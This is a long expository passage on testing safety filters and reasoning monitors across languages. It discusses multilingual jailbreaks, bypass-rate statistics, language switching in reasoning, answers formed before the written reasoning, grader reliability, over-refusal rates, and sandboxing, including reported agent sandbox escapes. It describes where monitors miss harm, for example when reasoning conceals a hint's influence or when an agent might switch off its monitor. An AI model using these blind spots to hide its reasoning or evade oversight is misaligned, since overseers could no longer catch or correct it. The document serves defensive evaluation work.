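Translating every message into English lets a builder use the best English filter with a single threshold, but it adds a model call to every message and delays the filter's decision. The delay matters most for filters that can stop an answer while the model is still writing. HaloGuard 2.0 takes about 24 milliseconds to score the next token of 64 answers at once, but a translator may have to wait for the end of a German or Japanese sentence because the verb often comes last.

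The more serious problem is lost meaning. A translator can soften a threat, render an idiom word for word, or turn a slur into a neutral term. Nobody seems to have compared translation with judging the original on the same set of messages, but a simple calculation shows what translation has to achieve:

share caught = share whose harmful meaning survives translation × share of harmful English text the filter catches

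HaloGuard 2.0-Poly catches 95.4% of harmful answers in English and 77.8% in Hindi. Translating Hindi answers into English before filtering them would match the Hindi result if the translator preserved the harmful meaning in 77.8 / 95.4 = 82% of cases, which a good one may well do. In a language where the filter caught 93%, the translator would have to preserve the meaning in 97% of cases. Translation is most useful where the filter is weak and the translator is strong. The calculation assumes that translated text is as easy to judge as original English, and it ignores false alarms.

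*CultureGuard* (2025) translated safety examples with Google Translate, translated them back into English, and kept only those that an English guard model labelled the same way as before. A builder can estimate how much meaning survives translation by running this check on labelled messages and recording how many labels change. However, using the check to clean a dataset removes the sentences whose harm is hardest to translate, which makes the remaining data easier than real messages.

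Translation systems also tend to be weak in the languages where filters are weak, because both depend on training data. A poor translation from Amharic can be fluent English with the wrong content, which gives the filter no sign of the error. A mismatch between two systems' translations of a message is a reason to send it to someone who speaks the language. Checking both the original and the translation, and flagging the message if either looks harmful, catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

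Translation may help with agents for another reason. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that the extra changes of verdict occurred mainly where the agent's notes restated the original English request. They suggest that guards react to the mismatch between the two versions of the request. If so, translating the request into the language of the notes could remove the problem, though they did not test this.

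### Reasoning that changes language

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they sometimes switch languages partway through. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early example, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that its developers rewarded correct answers in the required format, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the model ended up mixing languages. Such training doesn't penalize a switch that leaves the answer correct, and it will reinforce one that helps the model answer correctly.

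Some language switches seem to help. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that switching between Chinese and English can improve reasoning, damage it or make no difference. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) examined more than 80,000 reasoning texts and found that frequent switching was correlated with wrong answers, and switches that preserved the meaning with right ones. Hard problems might cause both the frequent switching and the errors.

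For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for staying in one language. They reported a slight loss of performance and accepted it because the text became easier to read.

The drawbacks of training a model to reason in a language other than English depend on how well it already knows that language. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, rewarded two related models with 8 billion parameters for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 reasoning texts from Qwen-3-8B contained any Japanese. A version of the same model with additional training on Japanese text reasoned in Japanese every time after a few hundred steps. It remained competitive on most English mathematics, science and coding tests, but did worse than models reasoning in English on several Japanese tests. It also got worse at moral and cultural questions. Its score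 on a test of Japanese commonsense morality fell from 88.3% before the reasoning training to 86.7% afterward. Jinnai attributes this decline to training data that consisted mostly of mathematics, code and logic, so the language itself may not be the cause.

*MET* (2026) likewise found that forcing an untrained Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language worsened its moral judgments. After training, the model reasoned in that language about 90% of the time without being forced, and scored slightly higher than the original model did when free to choose its language.

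Jinnai's model also developed a habit of starting its reasoning with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. It did this in 85% of its reasoning texts, even for ordinary mathematics. A filter that treats talk of permission as a sign of wrongdoing would flag most of these texts, including harmless ones.

Without such training, a model may reason in a language that neither the user nor the monitor's builder expects. On a Japanese version of a science test, only 34% of Qwen-3-8B's reasoning texts contained any hiragana, a script used only for Japanese. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a legibility score of zero to any reasoning that departs from the prompt's language. This is a cautious way to spot anomalies, but it doesn't measure whether a monitor can understand the text. English reasoning about a Japanese question may be easier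 for a monitor to read than Japanese reasoning.

Whether monitors read switched passages as well as the rest is still an open question, since no published test seems to address it. There are reasons for doubt. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 only on final answers, so long reasoning texts are unfamiliar to it in any language. The results for romanised Hindi show that guard models can fail on an unexpected script even in a language they officially support. A builder could adapt Demirkiran and Ernstberger's design to find out:

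1. Collect reasoning texts in which one passage reveals the problem, such as a plan to hide an error.
2. Translate only that passage into each language the model is known to switch to.
3. Compare the monitor's verdicts on the original and altered texts, and measure its ordinary variation by changing only the spacing.
4. Do the same with harmless texts, to see whether the switch alone triggers an alarm.

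### Answers that form before the model writes them

A monitor that reads written reasoning can miss what the model leaves out, even if it understands every language perfectly. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, in *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, report that across 13 languages, when models followed a misleading hint, their reasoning usually concealed its influence. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that models rely on their written steps more in some languages than in others.

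The January 2026 study *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* measured how early an answer forms. It used 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and three sizes of a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen. The researchers made each model reason in the language of the question, cut the reasoning off after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and had the model answer immediately. At each cut-off r they recorded two quantities:

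a(r) = share of problems answered correctly

g(r) = share of those correct answers that the model had already written in its reasoning

latent reasoning score = average of a(r) × [1 − g(r)] over all cut-offs

If a model gets 60% of problems right after a fifth of its reasoning, and has already written the answer in a tenth of those cases, that cut-off contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. The last column divides the score by the average accuracy, which gives the approximate share of correct answers that came before the model had written them.

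| Language | Average accuracy | Latent reasoning score | Score / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 76% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.47 | 75% |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 67% |
| Bengali | 0.61 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |

The study concludes that latent reasoning is weaker in low-resource languages. The gap was even wider in the smallest model, which scored 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili. The last column is more relevant to a monitor. The Swahili score is low because the model gets fewer answers right, not because it writes them down sooner. When the large model solves a Swahili problem, its written reasoning seems to lag behind the answer at least as much as in English.

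Some of the early answers came from memory. The researchers took problems that a model could solve without written reasoning and changed one number in each. The largest model still gave the old answer in 32% of cases in English, 37% in Swahili and 47% in Japanese. About a tenth of the edits did not change the correct answer, so these figures slightly overstate memorisation. A remembered answer is no easier for a text monitor to catch than a computed one, because in both cases the model has the answer before it writes the steps.

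Problem difficulty affected the latent reasoning score much more than language did. On competition mathematics, the score was at most 0.06 in every language, because the models seldom found the answer without writing out the work. Training also mattered. Nemotron-32B, which builds on the same base model but learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored only 0.11 in English on the school problems despite an average accuracy of 0.88. It often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning and then kept reasoning.

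The researchers also used the logit lens to show that the correct answer rose through the rankings at similar depths in all 11 languages. An internal monitor might therefore be able to read the same layers for every language. However, these answers were numbers, which look the same in every language, so a concept such as deception may behave differently.

A builder can apply the cut-off method to the behaviour a monitor is supposed to catch. Suppose an agent hides an error and mentions its plan to do so halfway through its reasoning. The builder can stop the reasoning just before that point and make the agent act. If it still hides the error, the decision did not depend on the passage mentioning the plan, and in similar cases the model may hide an error without writing such a passage for the monitor to read.

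## Testing the complete system in many languages

In a deployed system, a harmful request does damage only if the model answers it and no monitor stops the answer. A tester can check whether this happens more often outside English by sending the same requests in several languages and recording what the model did separately from what each monitor did. Most published studies record only the model's behaviour, so they don't test the monitors.

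### Early findings and MultiJail

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages after refusing them in English. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the share of requests that got past its safeguards rose from under 1% in English to 79% in low-resource languages. The 79% figure counts a request as successful if it worked in any of several languages, so the rate for a single language was lower.

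In the same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages. Requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw a harmful answer as those in high-resource languages, even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards.

Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, but researchers still use MultiJail. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran it on 16 models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They tested each model at up to four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. They collected ten answers per request in each language from each configuration, about 1.9 million in all, and used GPT-5.2 to grade them.

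### Four reasons for an unsafe answer

A failure rate reflects several causes. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates pupils' abilities and questions' difficulties from the same set of answers. They treated the model as the pupil, each harmful request as a question, and a safe answer as the correct one.

| Quantity | What it measures |
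|---|---|
| θ | How safely a model behaves in general |
| β | How hard a request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder a language makes requests in general |
| τ | How much harder one request is in one language, beyond γ |

In simplified form:

probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β − γ − τ)))

For English, γ and τ are zero, so if θ is 2.0 and β is 0.5, the model answers safely 82% of the time. In a language with a γ of 0.3, this falls to 77%, and a bad translation that adds a τ of 2.0 lowers it further, to 31%. A high γ suggests that the model needs more safety training in that language, while a high τ is a reason to look at the individual request first. The full version also lets a model's safety vary by language, and lets some requests separate safer models from less safe ones more sharply than others do.

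The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because a change in either could make every request harder by 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that most values of τ are near zero, and fix the scale with 40 "anchor" requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages. In simulations, this method worked well when some requests became harder and others easier. When half of all requests became harder by the same amount, 60% of the anchors were faulty, which is worse than choosing them at random.

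### When English is the least safe language

English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so the count by model is more informative, but the share is similar (6 of 16). Grok's overall failure rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often fitted the older pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

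A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check Grok's answers for signs of misunderstanding, such as a reply unrelated to the question. It found them in about 4% of Javanese answers and 2% of answers across the three low-resource languages, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. But they instructed it to count every refusal as a sign of understanding. A model that refuses because it recognises one alarming word would pass this check, so some of the safe answers may still not reflect an understanding of the request.

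Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. It also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second test, XSafety. Eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations showed it there than on the first test. Whether English is a model's weakest language therefore depends partly on the requests used in the test.

Particular requests caused more trouble in low-resource languages. Even after allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps more often involved physical crimes such as theft than abstract harms such as discrimination. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between attempts, so testing each request only once is least reliable there.

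### Counting only requests that were safe in English

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, with more worrying results. The study counts only requests that a model handled safely in English:

bypass rate = requests safe in English but unsafe in the other language / requests safe in English

Without this condition, a request that a model answers harmfully in every language would look like a failure caused by translation. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

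The condition has a side effect, which these invented results for 100 requests illustrate:

| | Unsafe in language X | Safe in language X |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 10 | 20 |
| Safe in English | 10 | 60 |

The bypass rate is 10 / 70, or 14%, although the model gave fewer unsafe answers in language X (20) than in English (30). The rate doesn't count the 20 requests that got unsafe answers only in English. A model can therefore have a substantial bypass rate and still be less safe in English, as Grok was. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to.

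Chance also raises the bypass rate. A model that gives an unsafe answer to any request one time in ten, whatever the language, has a bypass rate of 10%. A tester can estimate the part due to chance by collecting a second set of English answers and calculating the bypass rate from the first English set to the second.

Migone found that failures were concentrated in certain language families, and that the order of the families was similar for most models. This order is hard to interpret because it correlates with garbled translations. A model may have failed more often in one family because its safeguards are weaker there, or because the translated requests made less sense. The differences between models in this pattern are better evidence because they remained after every control in the study.

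Nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of applying the English condition, although their answers were the same each time. One possible reason is that each model has its own set of requests that it handles safely in English. A model that refuses only the most blatant requests in English is tested on only those in the other languages, which makes its bypass rate look better.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study. Welo Data is a data vendor, so it may have a commercial interest in the result. A later Welo Data press document (2026) reports that unsafe answers involving hate and discrimination rose from under 10% in English to 40–50% in several low-resource languages.

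### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

Many answers to harmful requests are neither refusals nor harmful. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, combined 140 requests written as deliberate attacks with 140 about harms in realistic situations. They translated them all into five Indian languages, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations. A large Llama model then judged separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table shows averages over GPT-OSS 20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Its last column is 100% minus the other two.

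| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Harmful answers were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. Most of this comes from Llama-3-8B. Its rate exceeded 45% in both languages, which added at least 15 points to each three-model average.

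The last column includes answers that missed the point. For example, one model responded to a harmful request in Kannada with remarks about the Kannada language and the region's silk. The column also includes cases where the model wrote something harmful and a separate filter blocked it. By Shukla and colleagues' own figures, this group is about as large in English as in Indian languages, although they see its size as evidence that safety breaks down in Indian languages.

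The study's claim that refusals collapse outside English has a similar problem. It relies on an English refusal rate of 82.7% from a different study, but the English rate measured in this study was 39.3%, lower than in Hindi or Marathi. This study also provides little evidence about realistic situations, because requests involving them mostly led to irrelevant answers. Its most useful result is the rise in harmful answers in Gujarati and Kannada, though it tested only three small or mid-sized models and used one automatic judge.

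A model that understands a language poorly can seem safe in it even without safeguards. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 never refused a request in Yoruba, and warns that low rates of harm in Yoruba often reflect a failure to understand the request. If so, a later version that understands Yoruba better could be more dangerous even with the same safety training. But a model can understand these languages well and still rarely cause harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and seldom gave harmful answers in any of them.

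### One model in four tests

Several studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so we can compare them to see how far a result depends on the test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used 75 requests from HarmBench. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, and Miao and colleagues used MultiJail and a translated set called AdvBench-x. The table shows the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer, except in the XSTest row, which shows the share the model did not refuse.

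| Test | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| XSTest | 2.5% | 19.4% | – |
| AdvBench-x | 1.5% | 40.1% | 48.6% |
| MultiJail | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

This model was less safe in Bengali than in English on all four tests, but its rate of unsafe responses in Bengali ranged from 11% to 50%. It was less safe in Swahili than in Bengali on AdvBench-x, but safer on MultiJail. Its MultiJail rate in Korean was 52.4%, higher than in either language, although Korean has far more training data.

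The graders also differed. The HarmBench study used a small Llama Guard model that does not officially support Bengali or Swahili, so it may have missed harmful answers. The study calculated each rate from only eight answers per language. These results are well below the 79% from 2023, but the model, the requests and the counting rule were different, so the comparison is a poor measure of progress.

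### Choosing requests and controls

Native speakers should check every translated request before the test. For Zhang and colleagues, native speakers rated 945 MultiJail translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. Six severe mistranslations were among the requests with the most extreme values of τ. One turned slang for a crime into an innocent everyday action. If a model answers the innocent request, a grader that sees the English original may wrongly record a failure. Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so checking translations matters most for judging individual requests.

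A good translation can still miss how people in a country would phrase a harmful request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that translated requests broke several open models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals, and that culturally adapted requests exposed failures that translated ones missed. Results for requests that mix languages or change scripts should also be reported separately, because *Minionese*, a test in 18 languages, found a different pattern of weaknesses for translation, language mixing and script changes.

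The test also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because a model that refused everything in Swahili would otherwise get a perfect score. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. The other model in the study refused unsafe prompts at a largely stable rate across languages, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in other languages. A set of harmful requests can also contain harmless ones. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests in MultiJail as benign or mostly harmless, and one asks how to protect a credit card from criminals.

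Refusal is also too narrow a measure of an answer. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, scored safety, helpfulness on harmless requests, and language quality separately. For harmful requests, testers should separately record whether the answer would help someone cause harm. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends comparing that help with what the user could find without the model. For chemical, biological or nuclear risks, these judgments require people who know both the language and the subject.

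Using the same requests in every language makes differences easier to detect. Only requests with different outcomes in two languages provide evidence of a gap. If 12 requests fail only in Swahili and 3 fail only in English, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. Several answers per request are better than one, but the tester should average them before comparing languages because answers to the same request are not independent.

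### Checking the grader in each language

Nearly all these studies use a language model as the grader, and its mistakes can create an apparent gap between languages. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful in both English and Javanese, and the grader catches 90% of them in each. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful in English and 6% in Javanese, the measured rates of harmful answers will be 5.5% and 10.2%.

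Simple agreement between a grader and a person can hide such errors, because most answers are safe. If each of them calls 95% of answers safe, they will agree about 90% of the time even if they judge at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Observed agreement in this example is 95%, but κ is only 0.47. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

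Zhang and colleagues calculated κ, a measure of agreement, in each language. Two people checked GPT-5.2 on 30 answers per language, and the researchers used a related measure to compare GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 945 answers.

| Language | People and GPT-5.2 | Three AI graders |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Italian | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| English | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | 0.73 |
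| Thai | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Swahili | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Bengali | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The perfect scores in the middle column may be too high. The study had native speakers only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali and used Google Translate for the other languages, so the people checking Korean, Arabic and Swahili could have missed anything the translation lost. The three languages with native speakers have some of the lowest scores. Thirty answers are also too few to distinguish most of these values.

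The choice of grader can change the measured failure rate. For one GPT-4o-mini configuration, the rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the grader. AI grading can be unreliable even in well-resourced languages. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI graders and human experts differed most in Japanese and Telugu in the joint government exercise mentioned earlier, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages.

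Native speakers should therefore grade a sample of answers in every language, and the sample should include a larger share of harmful and borderline cases so that errors on them are visible. If the AI grader's error rates differ between languages, the tester can correct the results or have people grade all the answers in the languages where the grader is least accurate. The Frontier Model Forum also advises reporting disagreements and results by language and type of harm instead of combining them into one score.

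### Recording refusal and detection separately

A high rate of harmful answers does not reveal a monitor's blind spot. Here are invented results for 100 harmful requests in each of two languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave a harmful answer | 40 | 10 |
| Monitor flagged the harmful answer | 38 | 2 |
| Harmful answer with no alarm | 2 | 8 |

A study that measured only the model's answers would call language A the more dangerous. But the monitor catches nearly everything there, whereas in language B it misses eight of ten harmful answers. The share that gets through is:

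undetected harm = share answered harmfully × share of those answers that the monitor misses

The monitor's miss rate on all requests can give a misleading estimate of how many harmful answers get through. Suppose an input monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the model answers 30 of the 100 and refuses the rest. If the monitor's overall miss rate of 20% also applied to those 30, six harmful answers would get through. But if the monitor flagged 66 of the 70 refused requests and only 14 of the 30 answered ones, 16 would get through. This can happen when the same unfamiliar wording gets past both the model's safeguards and the monitor. Aziz and colleagues found a strong overlap of this kind in Gemma (see the section on probes).

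The Frontier Model Forum notes that failures outside English could come from the model, from the filters around it, or from both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. A tester who has access to each part can do this in three runs:

1. Run the model without filters and save its answers and, if possible, its activations.
2. Run every monitor on the saved material without letting it block anything, and record its raw scores as well as its alarms.
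3. Run the complete product as a user would meet it.

If the filters were active in the first run, the tester couldn't grade how the model would have answered the blocked requests. The second run shows whether a missed case scored just below the threshold, which a separate threshold for that language might fix, or scored as low as a clearly harmless request. The third can reveal mistakes in how the parts fit together, such as a filter that applies the English threshold to Hausa. All three runs should include the harmless requests so the tester can compare false alarms between languages.

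If a model refuses almost every request in a language, it produces few harmful answers on which to test an output filter. The tester then needs a separate set of labelled answers in that language, or the filter might go untested until the model's refusals weaken. These answers can themselves be dangerous, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that they could leak through translators, translation services or annotation platforms.

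### Isolation for what monitors miss

Even a careful test covers only the requests and languages that someone thought to include. Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that monitors have a more fundamental limit because converting between activations and human language loses information. A model's words can therefore always fail to represent how it reached its output, a problem Mickens calls linguistic illegibility. It affects written reasoning, a model's criticism of its own answers, and probes for features that people define in words. If each of these can misrepresent the computation, none is guaranteed to catch every dangerous action.

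Mickens concludes that the sandbox (the restricted environment in which a model runs) also needs protections that do not depend on reading the model's language. One is taint tracking, in which the system marks all data the model produces, follows the marks as other programs use the data, and prevents the data from influencing specified parts of the system. This could stop an agent from changing its own monitor's settings, and it would work equally well whether the model reasoned in English, in Amharic or without writing anything.

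The argument establishes that monitors can fail, but not how often. The experiments with the Jacobian lens suggest that words read from activations often reflect something the model uses, though they capture only part of it. A monitor that catches most dangerous actions is valuable even if it can't be guaranteed to catch them all. The UK AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review, but acknowledges that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods.

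The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test, and Mickens argues that stronger sandboxing would have mitigated recent escapes of this kind. But Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's own judgment in hindsight, but it describes a case where an imperfect monitor could have given people time to act.

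Isolation also does little to prevent harmful text. A chatbot has to send text to its users, so dangerous advice in Hausa reaches them through the same channel as any other answer. Protection against such text depends mainly on refusals and monitors, and it is weaker in languages where those work less well.

An agent's monitor and its sandbox can each stop dangerous actions that the other misses. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions in English and 60% in Swahili, and the sandbox blocks 90% in either language. If the two fail independently, 2% of dangerous actions get through in English and 6% in Swahili. The failures would not be independent if the agent escaped its sandbox and then switched off the monitor, so the monitor should run somewhere the agent cannot reach.
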